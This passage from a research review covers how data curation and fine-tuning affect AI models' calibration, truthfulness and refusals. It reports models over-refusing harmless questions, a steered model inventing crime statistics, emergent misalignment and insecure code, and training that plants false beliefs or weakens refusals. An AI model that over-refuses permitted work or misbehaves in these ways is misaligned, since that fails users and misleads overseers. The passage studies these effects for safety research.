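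It's also unclear why new facts do this damage. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in open models, with a loss of about 15 points on known facts, but found that the damage depended on the names in the new facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of fact about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" did almost no damage, even with a million new facts.

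A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases, so this result favors interference between similar facts as the main cause. The earlier study partly supports this, since unknown facts did less than half as much damage to the model's answers on questions of a different type. If interference is the cause, training on checked answers about overdoses would mainly damage what the model knows about similar medicines. The damage is largely avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving too far from its earlier predictions, it learned the new facts nearly as well and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.

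### Can a model learn to abstain?

A developer who can't restore the missing knowledge can try training the model to answer "I don't know" instead. Gekhman and colleagues substituted that response for the original answers to all unknown facts, which made up half of one training set. The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas a model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Over all questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. The change also stopped longer training from reducing the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

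In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), Yang, Chern and colleagues had earlier compared several ways to teach a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to abstain. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions to estimate what the model knew. The simplest method taught the model to abstain on questions it had got wrong all ten times. Another added a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this" to the answers the model did give. A third used all ten samples but replaced each wrong answer with an admission of ignorance, so a question the model had got right three times appeared with three right answers and seven admissions.

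| Method | Abstained when it couldn't answer correctly | Abstained when it had previously answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% |
| Abstain if all ten answers were wrong | 47.7% | 9.9% |
| The same, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% |
| All ten samples | 67.7% | 15.9% |

The training carried over to a different set of questions, where the model trained on all ten samples abstained on 64.7% of those it couldn't answer, but also on 24.4% of those it had previously answered correctly. A model can learn to write "I'm about 90% confident" without being right 90% of the time, but Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the confidence phrases matched the model's accuracy, which they considered outside the scope of their work.

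Whether abstention works may depend on how an error arises. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish two types:

- **Unassociated errors** occur when the model knows little about the subject. Asked where the obscure Brenda Johnston was born, it might name Portland.
- **Associated errors** occur when a strong but misleading association produces the answer. A model that has often read about Barack Obama and Chicago might say that he was born there.

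The researchers sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. They called an error "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. That cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but the two groups behaved very differently in later tests.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to abstain on 1,000 errors of one type while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. They then tested it on new questions:

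| Errors used in training | Abstained on associated errors | Abstained on unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Associated | 33% | 23.5% |
| Unassociated | 28% | 82% |

Training on unassociated errors worked well for that type, although the model also abstained on 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors caught only a third of them. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal activity, which looks much the same when it recalls a true fact and when it follows a false association. The probability of the answer separated associated errors from correct answers no better than chance, so a confidence threshold would miss these errors as well.

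If this distinction applies to filtered models, the kind of errors they make should depend on how thoroughly the filter removes a subject. A model that has never seen a medical term should make mostly unassociated errors about it, which are easier to catch. That may be another reason token removal made refusal easier to teach in Rathi and Radford's experiment. Deleting only whole medical pages leaves many loose associations, and the resulting model's answer about botulism and Salmonella looks like an associated error. A popular myth that stays in the corpus should also create a strong association, so abstention training would probably do little against it.

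### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured calibration before and after harm filtering. The link between the two is therefore inferred from experiments on rare facts, new facts and later training, none of which tested a harmlessness filter.

The models built by O'Brien and colleagues would suit the missing test because they differ mainly in their filtering. For one filtered model, the team replaced the documents removed from the final stretch of training with approved ones to keep the share of science similar. A researcher could ask the filtered and unfiltered models short questions, without answer options, about the removed topics, nearby biology such as ordinary virology, and unrelated subjects. The researcher would then calculate the calibration error for each group separately. A single figure for the whole test could hide the effect, because a 50-point gap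 on 1% of the questions adds only half a point to the average.

The filtered model would almost certainly be less accurate on the removed topics. If its confidence fell by as much as its accuracy, the filter would have reduced its knowledge without making it overconfident. The developer could give both models the same fine-tuning and preference training, then repeat the test. If overconfidence appeared only after this later training, the developer should change that training and could leave the filter alone.

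To study safe but false text, a researcher would need a different comparison, between a model trained on a myth and one trained on the same pages with the myth corrected. The researcher would have to score both against an outside reference, because a model that repeats the myth with 95% confidence may match its own corpus perfectly. For preference training, the Llama 3.1 8B models that Zahraei and colleagues trained with and without safety data already provide a suitable pair.

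## How does the choice change what a model refuses?

A curator's decision can also affect whether a model answers or refuses. When a harmlessness filter flags an accurate answer in a fine-tuning set, the curator can keep the answer, delete it along with its question, or keep the question and replace the answer with a refusal. Training on that refusal can make the model more likely to refuse other questions that look similar.

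### How examples teach refusal

Suppose a small fine-tuning set contains these examples:

| Question | Answer in the training set |
|---|---|
| How could I poison someone with paracetamol? | Refusal |
| How soon after a paracetamol overdose does liver damage appear? | Refusal, in place of an accurate answer |
| How do I descale a kettle? | Instructions |
| What is the capital of Peru? | Lima |

The word "paracetamol" predicts every refusal in this set, so the model can fit the examples without learning anything about intent. It may refuse to say whether paracetamol is safe to take with coffee. If the curator had kept the accurate answer about liver damage, the word would not predict refusal, and the model would have to rely on something else, such as whether the user wants to poison someone.

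Stock phrases make this shortcut easier. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training answer, given the question and the tokens before it. If every refusal opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't", the first word effectively determines whether the model refuses or answers, before it has written anything about what the request involves.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found both a benefit and a drawback to such examples. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses, mostly refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Without these examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions in one test. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them made the models much less harmful and barely changed their scores on general tests.

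With 2,000 examples, however, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The prompts came from an early version of XSTest, a collection of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few questions like these.

Sensitivity to wording can also make a model comply when it should refuse. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

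### Reasons without a stock refusal

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested which part of a refusal causes the problem. They took 256 safety examples from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data and split each response into a stock refusal sentence and the reasons for refusing. They trained copies of the same model on different combinations of these parts, along with 1,024 ordinary examples.

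The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests in two harmful test sets and two harmless ones. A partial or overcautious answer to a harmless question didn't count as compliance.

| Safety responses used in training | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
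| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

The model trained with an opening refusal sentence refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on reasons alone explained how to do it, but when asked how to blow up a house, it gave no instructions and said that doing so is illegal and dangerous.

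Kim and Kim describe the models' safety as comparable, which is roughly right. Compliance with the MaliciousInstruct requests rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral-7B. On four sets of prompts designed to get around safety training, average harmful compliance was about the same with the refusal sentence (21% for Llama and 16% for Mistral) as without it (20% and 15%).

A repeated opening of any kind seems to encourage the model to rely on surface cues, so the refusal wording itself may not be the main cause of the lower compliance. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, almost as low as the 39% with a single refusal sentence. Using 15 differently worded refusal sentences raised compliance to 55%.

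They also tied the refusal sentence to single words. In one version, only the responses to harmful requests containing "shoot" began with the sentence. The resulting model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone. Repeating the experiment with "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal" lowered compliance for each word too.

These tests are small, with 50 harmless questions per word. Compliance with the "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the sentence was tied to "money", but it also fell to 42% when the sentence was tied to any of the other words, so most of the drop must have another cause.

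### Harmless questions that look harmful

Curators can also add harmless questions that contain alarming words, so that the words stop predicting refusal. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of about 16,000 such questions. One language model wrote them, a second judged whether they were unsafe, and a group of other models tried to answer them. A question stayed in the set only if at least one model refused it and a final check found it harmless.

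The training responses don't simply answer the question. They distinguish its safe and unsafe readings, answer the safe one in detail and warn about the other. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 12,000 ordinary examples, with or without 1,300 of these. The table shows the share of responses that they counted as successful:

| Test | Llama-3 8B without | Llama-3 8B with | Qwen-2.5 7B without | Qwen-2.5 7B with |
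|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseReject (harmless) | 57.4% | 98.8% | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| OR-Bench (harmless) | 44.6% | 64.7% | 53.3% | 77.5% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Sorry-Bench (harmful) | 94.7% | 95.6% | 91.8% | 94.7% |

The scoring favors this method because it counts a guarded answer, one that engages with a request but leaves out anything dangerous, as a success for both harmless and harmful requests. The training responses teach models to give guarded answers, and a model that gave them to every request would score 100% on every test. The results therefore show that the models refused outright less often, but not that they got better at telling harmless questions from harmful ones. The gains on OR-Bench, which other researchers built, are probably a better guide to how the models would handle unfamiliar questions.

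Another comparison shows why over-refusal and safety need to be measured together. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B only on general reasoning examples, it succeeded on 97.3% of the harmless FalseReject questions. But it responded safely to only 17.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, so its low over-refusal was largely due to how rarely it refused anything. Adding FalseReject examples with written-out reasoning raised both figures to 100%.

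### Pairs on either side of the line

Some developers need a model to refuse only certain requests within a subject. A civics tutor, for example, should explain how an election works but may need to refuse to write propaganda aimed at particular voters. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B this distinction. Their method, boundary-aware self-distillation, trains the model on refusals and answers it wrote itself.

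They first had the model write refusals of manipulative political requests, checked them with a classifier and fine-tuned the model on them. With the most thorough version of this refusal data, the results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful political requests | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe responses on three general tests of harm | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest questions | 2.0% | 74.0% |

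Judged only by the two measures of harm, this would be an excellent model, but it refused three-quarters of the harmless questions.

The team then made pairs of requests on the same political topic, one harmful and one harmless, and added harmless ones, along with answers, to the training data. They tested this on a model trained with a simpler version of the refusal data, using 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. So the model answered 443 more harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones.

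The value of that trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On this test set, the added data is worthwhile unless a missed harmful request does more than about seven times as much harm as a wrong refusal. In ordinary use, harmless political questions probably far outnumber manipulative ones, which would favor adding the data. But the test covers only one subject, and its pairs came from the same kind of generator as the training data, so the method may work less well on real users' questions.

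The source of the harmless answers mattered too. In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with the model's own checked answers to almost the same questions. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. The team hadn't checked the outside answers, so the drop in over-refusal could come from the checking as well as from the change of source.

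### Does making a model more truthful weaken its refusals?

If safety training can suppress accurate answers, training for truthfulness might weaken refusals. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in Llama-3-8B. They identified a direction in the model's internal activity associated with false answers, then steered the activity in the opposite direction by increasing amounts.

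They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and harmful compliance with two sets of dangerous requests:

| Steering strength | TruthfulQA score | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7% | 61.3% |
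| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Small steps had little effect on refusals or truthfulness. The truthfulness score fell slightly at strength 1 and was only 1.2 points above the start at strength 2. Larger gains came with a collapse in refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to some of the model's components contributing to both false answers and refusals.

A model that answers more questions isn't necessarily more truthful. The study illustrates a "truthful" response to a sensitive question with a list of crime rates per 100,000 people that includes 3,444.6, 5,444.6 and 2,444.9. The repeated digits suggest that the model invented the rates.

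The experiment is also only indirectly relevant to curators, because it edits a model's activity, and removing false pages from a corpus might not have the same effect. In a part of the study closer to a curator's work, the team fine-tuned the model on harmless common-sense questions with correct answers. Compliance with AdvBench requests rose from 0.8% to 2.9% with one standard method and to 9.2% with another. But the TruthfulQA scores didn't improve, so greater truthfulness can't explain the weaker refusals.

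When the team protected the internal features associated with refusal during this fine-tuning, harmful compliance was 0.6%. The model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 34.8 to 36.5. The gain is small, but it shows that improving truthfulness doesn't have to weaken refusal.

### Harmful answers and knowledge of harm

Another study suggests that a model's ability to produce harmful answers is largely separate from its other abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that this ability depends on about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 weights. Disabling those weights made several models much less able to produce harmful answers, even under attacks that normally get around refusals. The models kept most of their general abilities and could still recognize harmful requests and explain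 why they were dangerous.

Weights that the team found using one type of harm, such as malicious software, also mattered for other types, such as hate speech. The separation was clearer in safety-trained models than in models that had only been pretrained. The team tried to isolate factual knowledge in the same way but couldn't separate it from other abilities.

These results are compatible with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, who found an overlap between falsehood and refusal. Orgad and colleagues studied a model's ability to write harmful answers once it isn't refusing, and found it largely separate from refusal. If both studies are right, making a model more truthful could weaken its refusals even though its factual knowledge and its ability to write harmful answers are mostly separate.

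The separation isn't complete. The altered models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. Further training on harmful examples also restored much of the lost ability, so the knowledge must have remained. By contrast, filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data left models without that knowledge.

### When a refusal counts as truthful

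Over-refusal can also distort measurements of truthfulness. When models answer TruthfulQA's questions in their own words, the standard scoring counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful even though it tells the user nothing. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who created the benchmark, therefore included a separate score for informativeness.

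Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After safety training it refuses half of them, chosen without regard to whether it knows the answer:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| After safety training | 30 | 20 | 50 | 80% | 30% |

The truthfulness score rises by 20 points, although the model has gained no new information and gives half as many correct answers. Declining only the questions it couldn't answer would have been useful, but the truthfulness score alone doesn't distinguish that from declining questions it could have answered. A developer who compares two filtering methods by this score could choose the one that merely produces more refusals.

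Multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA avoid this problem because they compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers. Mahmoud and colleagues don't say how they scored the steering experiment, but extra credit for refusals is unlikely to explain the result, because the steered model refused fewer harmful requests as its truthfulness score rose.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

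The methods so far mostly try to improve how a model decides when to refuse. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing line of research instead tries to make safe responses more useful, with explanations and safer alternatives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's version, safe-completion training, which OpenAI first used in GPT-5.

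The researchers give an example of two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The difference in wording shouldn't have changed the response, whatever the right one was.

Safe-completion training therefore scores the response. During reinforcement learning, one model rates how well the response follows the safety policy and another rates how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

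reward = helpfulness × safety

A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, three responses to a dual-use question might compare like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation with a safer alternative | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

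A bare refusal gets little reward here, but it passes Reflection's judge for harmful requests. The user's intent still matters in one case, when someone openly states a plan to hurt people. Under OpenAI's policy, the model must then withhold even information it would otherwise give.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful for harmless and dual-use prompts, and more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

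The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. Human reviewers provide a better check. They judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy, and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

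GPT-5 also did better than o3, although the two models differ in many other ways. On prompts related to biological threats, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only answers judged unsafe, so they measure how serious the failures were, not how often they happened.

Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether the safe answers were true, and the reward has no separate term for accuracy. GPT-5 answered the neutrally worded fireworks request by withholding the technical details and referring the user to named fire-safety standards. If it had named the wrong standards, its safety score might well have been the same, and its helpfulness score would have fallen only if the grading model detected the mistake.

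## What can a curator do besides keep or delete?

A curator can reword a true but flagged page, cut only the flagged words (token removal), mark the page, confine what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer can later remove, or store it outside the model. A curator can also correct or label text that is safe but false. These methods differ in what the model learns, so one that suits a health page may be useless for a myth.

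### Rewriting flagged text

*Safety Pretraining* scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and rewrote flagged text on a large scale. For pages that scored 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. It was told to keep the facts, explain why the subject was sensitive and make each sentence safe to read alone. The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

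To compare these methods with deletion, the team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and gave them all safety training. It then fine-tuned them on ordinary mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The models complied with harmful requests at these rates:

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
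| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model less safe than leaving the corpus unchanged, while adding the rewritten pages lowered compliance by about ten points. The team suggests that a model has to see harmful material in context to learn how to respond to it.

These figures measure refusal, so they don't show whether the rewritten pages kept their facts. As evidence that they did, the team found that the finished models did about as well on standard tests as models trained on raw text. Such tests would miss many small losses, and one of the project's own examples contains several. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, that shows three Black victims, one lying on the ground and two hanging. According to the page,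 such postcards were popular souvenirs.

The new version is a conversation between a parent and a child. In the excerpt the paper prints, the parent links lynching to racism, but the conversation leaves out the city, the year, the number of victims and the souvenir trade. The child also describes people hanging from trees, a detail that isn't in the original page and is wrong, since the mob in Duluth used a light pole. The rewriting model has turned a true but flagged page into a vaguer one with an error that a harmlessness filter wouldn't catch.

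Checking each claim in the new version against the original could catch such errors. This is easier than checking an ordinary web page because the curator already has the source. Checking the original's claims against the new version would show what the rewriting model left out.

### Marking the text instead

A curator can also leave the wording alone and add a marker. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this method, called conditional training. A reward model scores each piece of text, and the curator marks it "good" or "bad" based on the score. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model *p*(text), the probability of a piece of text, whereas conditional training teaches it *p*(text | marker), the probability of the text given its marker. After training, the developer puts the "good" marker in front of every prompt.

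The method reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten without lowering performance on ordinary tasks. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that covers the same work, reports that it generally did best of five ways to use preferences in pretraining. But filtering did better on a programming test, and a method that directly lowers the probability of bad text was more resistant when testers tried to provoke toxic output.

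*Safety Pretraining* adapts the idea by inserting a special token at random positions in unsafe passages. The inserted tokens amount to 5% of the passages' length, and safe text never contains them. When the trained model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and estimates how likely each is to lead to the token. It discards the half most likely to do so, then picks the remaining continuation with the highest probability under the model.

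After the mathematics fine-tuning, harmful compliance was about 8% when the team used tags in pretraining and about 30% when it used them only in fine-tuning. That difference probably overstates the benefit of early tagging, because the first model's pretraining apparently also included the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, while the second model had ordinary pretraining. A better baseline is the 20% harmful compliance with those additions but no tags.

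*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found that the best time to start the project's safety interventions depends on how the model will generate text. Starting at the beginning of pretraining gave the safest results when the model generated text with the search procedure, and starting in the middle was safest without it.

The usefulness of a tag depends on the filter that assigns it. If a classifier gives the paracetamol leaflet the same tag as a page of abuse, the model still learns the facts about overdoses, but the search procedure steers it away from stating them. The team tested for over-refusal with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no increase, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest drawback. The test graded helpfulness, so an answer with a wrong dose could still pass.

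### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Rewriting and tagging leave most of the knowledge in the model, which is a problem if the knowledge itself is dangerous. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to collect such knowledge in a small set of reserved parameters that the developer can later erase. Their method treats text in three ways during training:

- **Text labeled as the target subject:** the model reads it with all its parameters, but training adjusts only the reserved ones.
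- **Text labeled as another subject:** the model reads it with the reserved parameters set to zero, so it learns to work without them.
- **Text without a confident label:** training proceeds normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Unlike filtering, the method tolerates missed documents. Once the reserved parameters have learned biology from labeled pages, an unlabeled biology page mostly adjusts those same parameters, so erasing them also removes much of what the model learned from that page.

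Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to erase its Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After erasure, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

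Researchers also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The resulting model predicted biology articles worse than a model trained without biology pages, and worse than a strictly filtered model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science. But it kept more knowledge of the three neighboring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. Both this model and the strictly filtered one needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to recover the lost ability, compared with 50 steps for a model whose knowledge was suppressed after training. The removal method needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability.

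In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a small module each. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, so a developer could switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Training a separate filtered model for each of five combinations took five times as much compute.

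Roland and colleagues measured removal by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the subject equally well. When half of the training data had no labels, the model with its modules switched off matched an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model matched one 85% of the way through. The module method clearly removed more, but it still left a lot of ability. The researchers think most of a small model's skill at any subject comes from general language ability. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models did widen as models grew.

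Both studies measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether someone could use the models to do harm. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later fine-tuning or preference training would weaken the separation. Some knowledge may be impossible to separate, because vaccine and weapons research share much of their biology.

### A database for trusted users

A curator can also leave dual-use text out of training and store it in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this in *Deep Ignorance*, where they filtered biology text out of pretraining. When an approved virologist asks a question, the system would find the relevant flagged papers and add them to the prompt. Other users would get an answer from the filtered model alone.

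The filtered models could use an abstract supplied in the prompt, but only on multiple-choice questions written so that the abstract made them easy. A model trained on virology might be better at helping a virologist work out why an experiment failed, because that may take background knowledge that no single paper supplies.

The database could also conflict with other safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Filtered models with this safeguard did badly on the questions even when the abstract was in the prompt. This protects well against a stranger who pastes in a dangerous paper, but it would also make the database useless to the virologist. A developer would have to serve approved users a version without the safeguard.

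Unlike a module, a database lets the curator correct or withdraw a paper without retraining the model, and lets the model cite its sources. But it gives no protection if the model can find the same papers on the web with its other tools. It also requires a company to host the model and check who its users are, so it can't control what people do with a model they have downloaded.

### Correcting falsehoods without deleting them

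Deleting a page that contains a myth keeps the model from learning the myth there, but users will still ask about it. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes "model immunization", fine-tuning a model on false claims that are explicitly labeled and paired with corrections. It recommends that these make up 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning text.

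They tested the idea on four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had debunked and 30,609 ordinary questions with answers. On average, the models went from rejecting 45.8% of 200 new false claims to rejecting 76.0%, and their TruthfulQA score rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Training only on health claims partly carried over to other subjects, with the model rejecting 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political ones.

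All 200 test claims were false, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. A fair test would include true claims that sound doubtful. The comparison was also with the original models, so some of the gain may have come from the ordinary questions and answers. The labeled falsehoods probably contributed too, because Mistral-7B's rejection rate rose from 64.5% with a 2% dose to 79.0% with a 5% dose. With a 20% dose it reached 85.0%, but the model's MMLU score fell by about three points.

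The form of the label turns out to be crucial. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, invented six false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B on documents that presented each claim in different ways, then measured how often its answers treated the claim as true:

| How the documents treat the claim | Belief after training |
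|---|---|
| They state it as fact | 92.4% |
| Long warnings before and after the text call it false | 88.6% |
| They also give the true version | 39.9% |
| The sentence itself denies it ("did not win") | 0% and 7% |

The last row covers only two claims. Belief averaged 2.5% before training and 15.3% when the researchers put the documents with warnings into the prompt instead of training on them, so the warnings worked in the prompt but had little effect in training. Labeling a claim as fictional or as having a 3% chance of being true also failed. Slocum and colleagues had seen the same problem when they planted false facts. Their disclaimers weakened only the most implausible beliefs.

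For the Great Wall myth, the curator should therefore change the sentence to "Astronauts can't see the Great Wall from the Moon" rather than rely on a warning at the top of the page. Raza and colleagues' examples may have worked because they train the model to write the correction itself. But even a denial may not work completely. After being trained repeatedly on statements that an invented man was not a dentist, the model denied that he was one but still sometimes wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank.

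The risk may be lower in ordinary pretraining, because a web corpus usually also contains pages that state the truth. One of the researchers recalled an unpublished test in which half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it. The model ended up with almost no belief in the more outlandish claims.

### Telling the model to misbehave during training

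Some fine-tuning examples teach a useful skill and a bad habit together, and a curator may not be able to separate them. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes training on such examples with an added instruction that asks for the bad habit, then leaving the instruction out when the model is in use.

The first test of this method trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits, but when every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English and often used capitals. The next test used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code, and broad misconduct nearly disappeared.

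Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the bad habit less surprising. If the instruction already explains why the answer is in Spanish, the model can predict the answer without changing its general behavior. An instruction unrelated to the bad habit had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues found something similar in another short, unpublished test. The model didn't learn to treat a false claim as true when a message before each document already described the claim and the training loss excluded that message.

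However, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code. The instruction mentioned malice, and it prevented malice from spreading to other subjects. A curator who used inoculation on polite false answers might avoid the broader misconduct but still teach the false answers, so correcting them is better where possible.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the bad behavior can also return when a prompt resembles the training instruction, as in their Obvious Lies experiment, even if the prompt is harmless or means the opposite. Including reasoning in the training answers weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid accidental triggers by using an invented token. Before fine-tuning, they taught a 120-billion-parameter model that AI systems misbehave only when this token is present.

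They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in every prompt. When prompted without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't had the preparation. But ordinary inoculation prompting worked better, and the results didn't reliably carry over to a smaller and a larger model. Similar prompts also still brought the behavior back.

### A simple decision rule

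A curator has to choose between these methods for millions of documents, so some rule is necessary. The one below is only an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. Keep a text as a plain assertion when

*qV* > *pH* + (1 − *q*)*F*

Here *q* is the chance that the text is accurate and *V* is its value if it is. The chance that it contributes to harm is *p*, and *H* is the cost of that harm. *F* is the cost of teaching the model a falsehood. With *V* = 1, *H* = 10 and *F* = 2, three texts compare like this:

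| Text | *q* | *p* | Expected value | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health page | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | Keep |
| Dual-use protocol | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 2.00 + 0.10 = 2.10 | Don't keep as it is |
| Polite myth | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 1.80 = 1.90 | Correct or label |

The health page and the protocol are equally accurate and differ only in their risk of harm. At that level of accuracy, the curator should keep a text only if *p* is below 0.085. The curator should keep a text as harmless as the myth only if *q* is above 0.7.

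The health page needs no special treatment, even if a classifier flags it. A company that hosts its own model could keep the protocol in a restricted database or a removable module. If it plans to release the model for download, it should first delete the protocol or erase the module.

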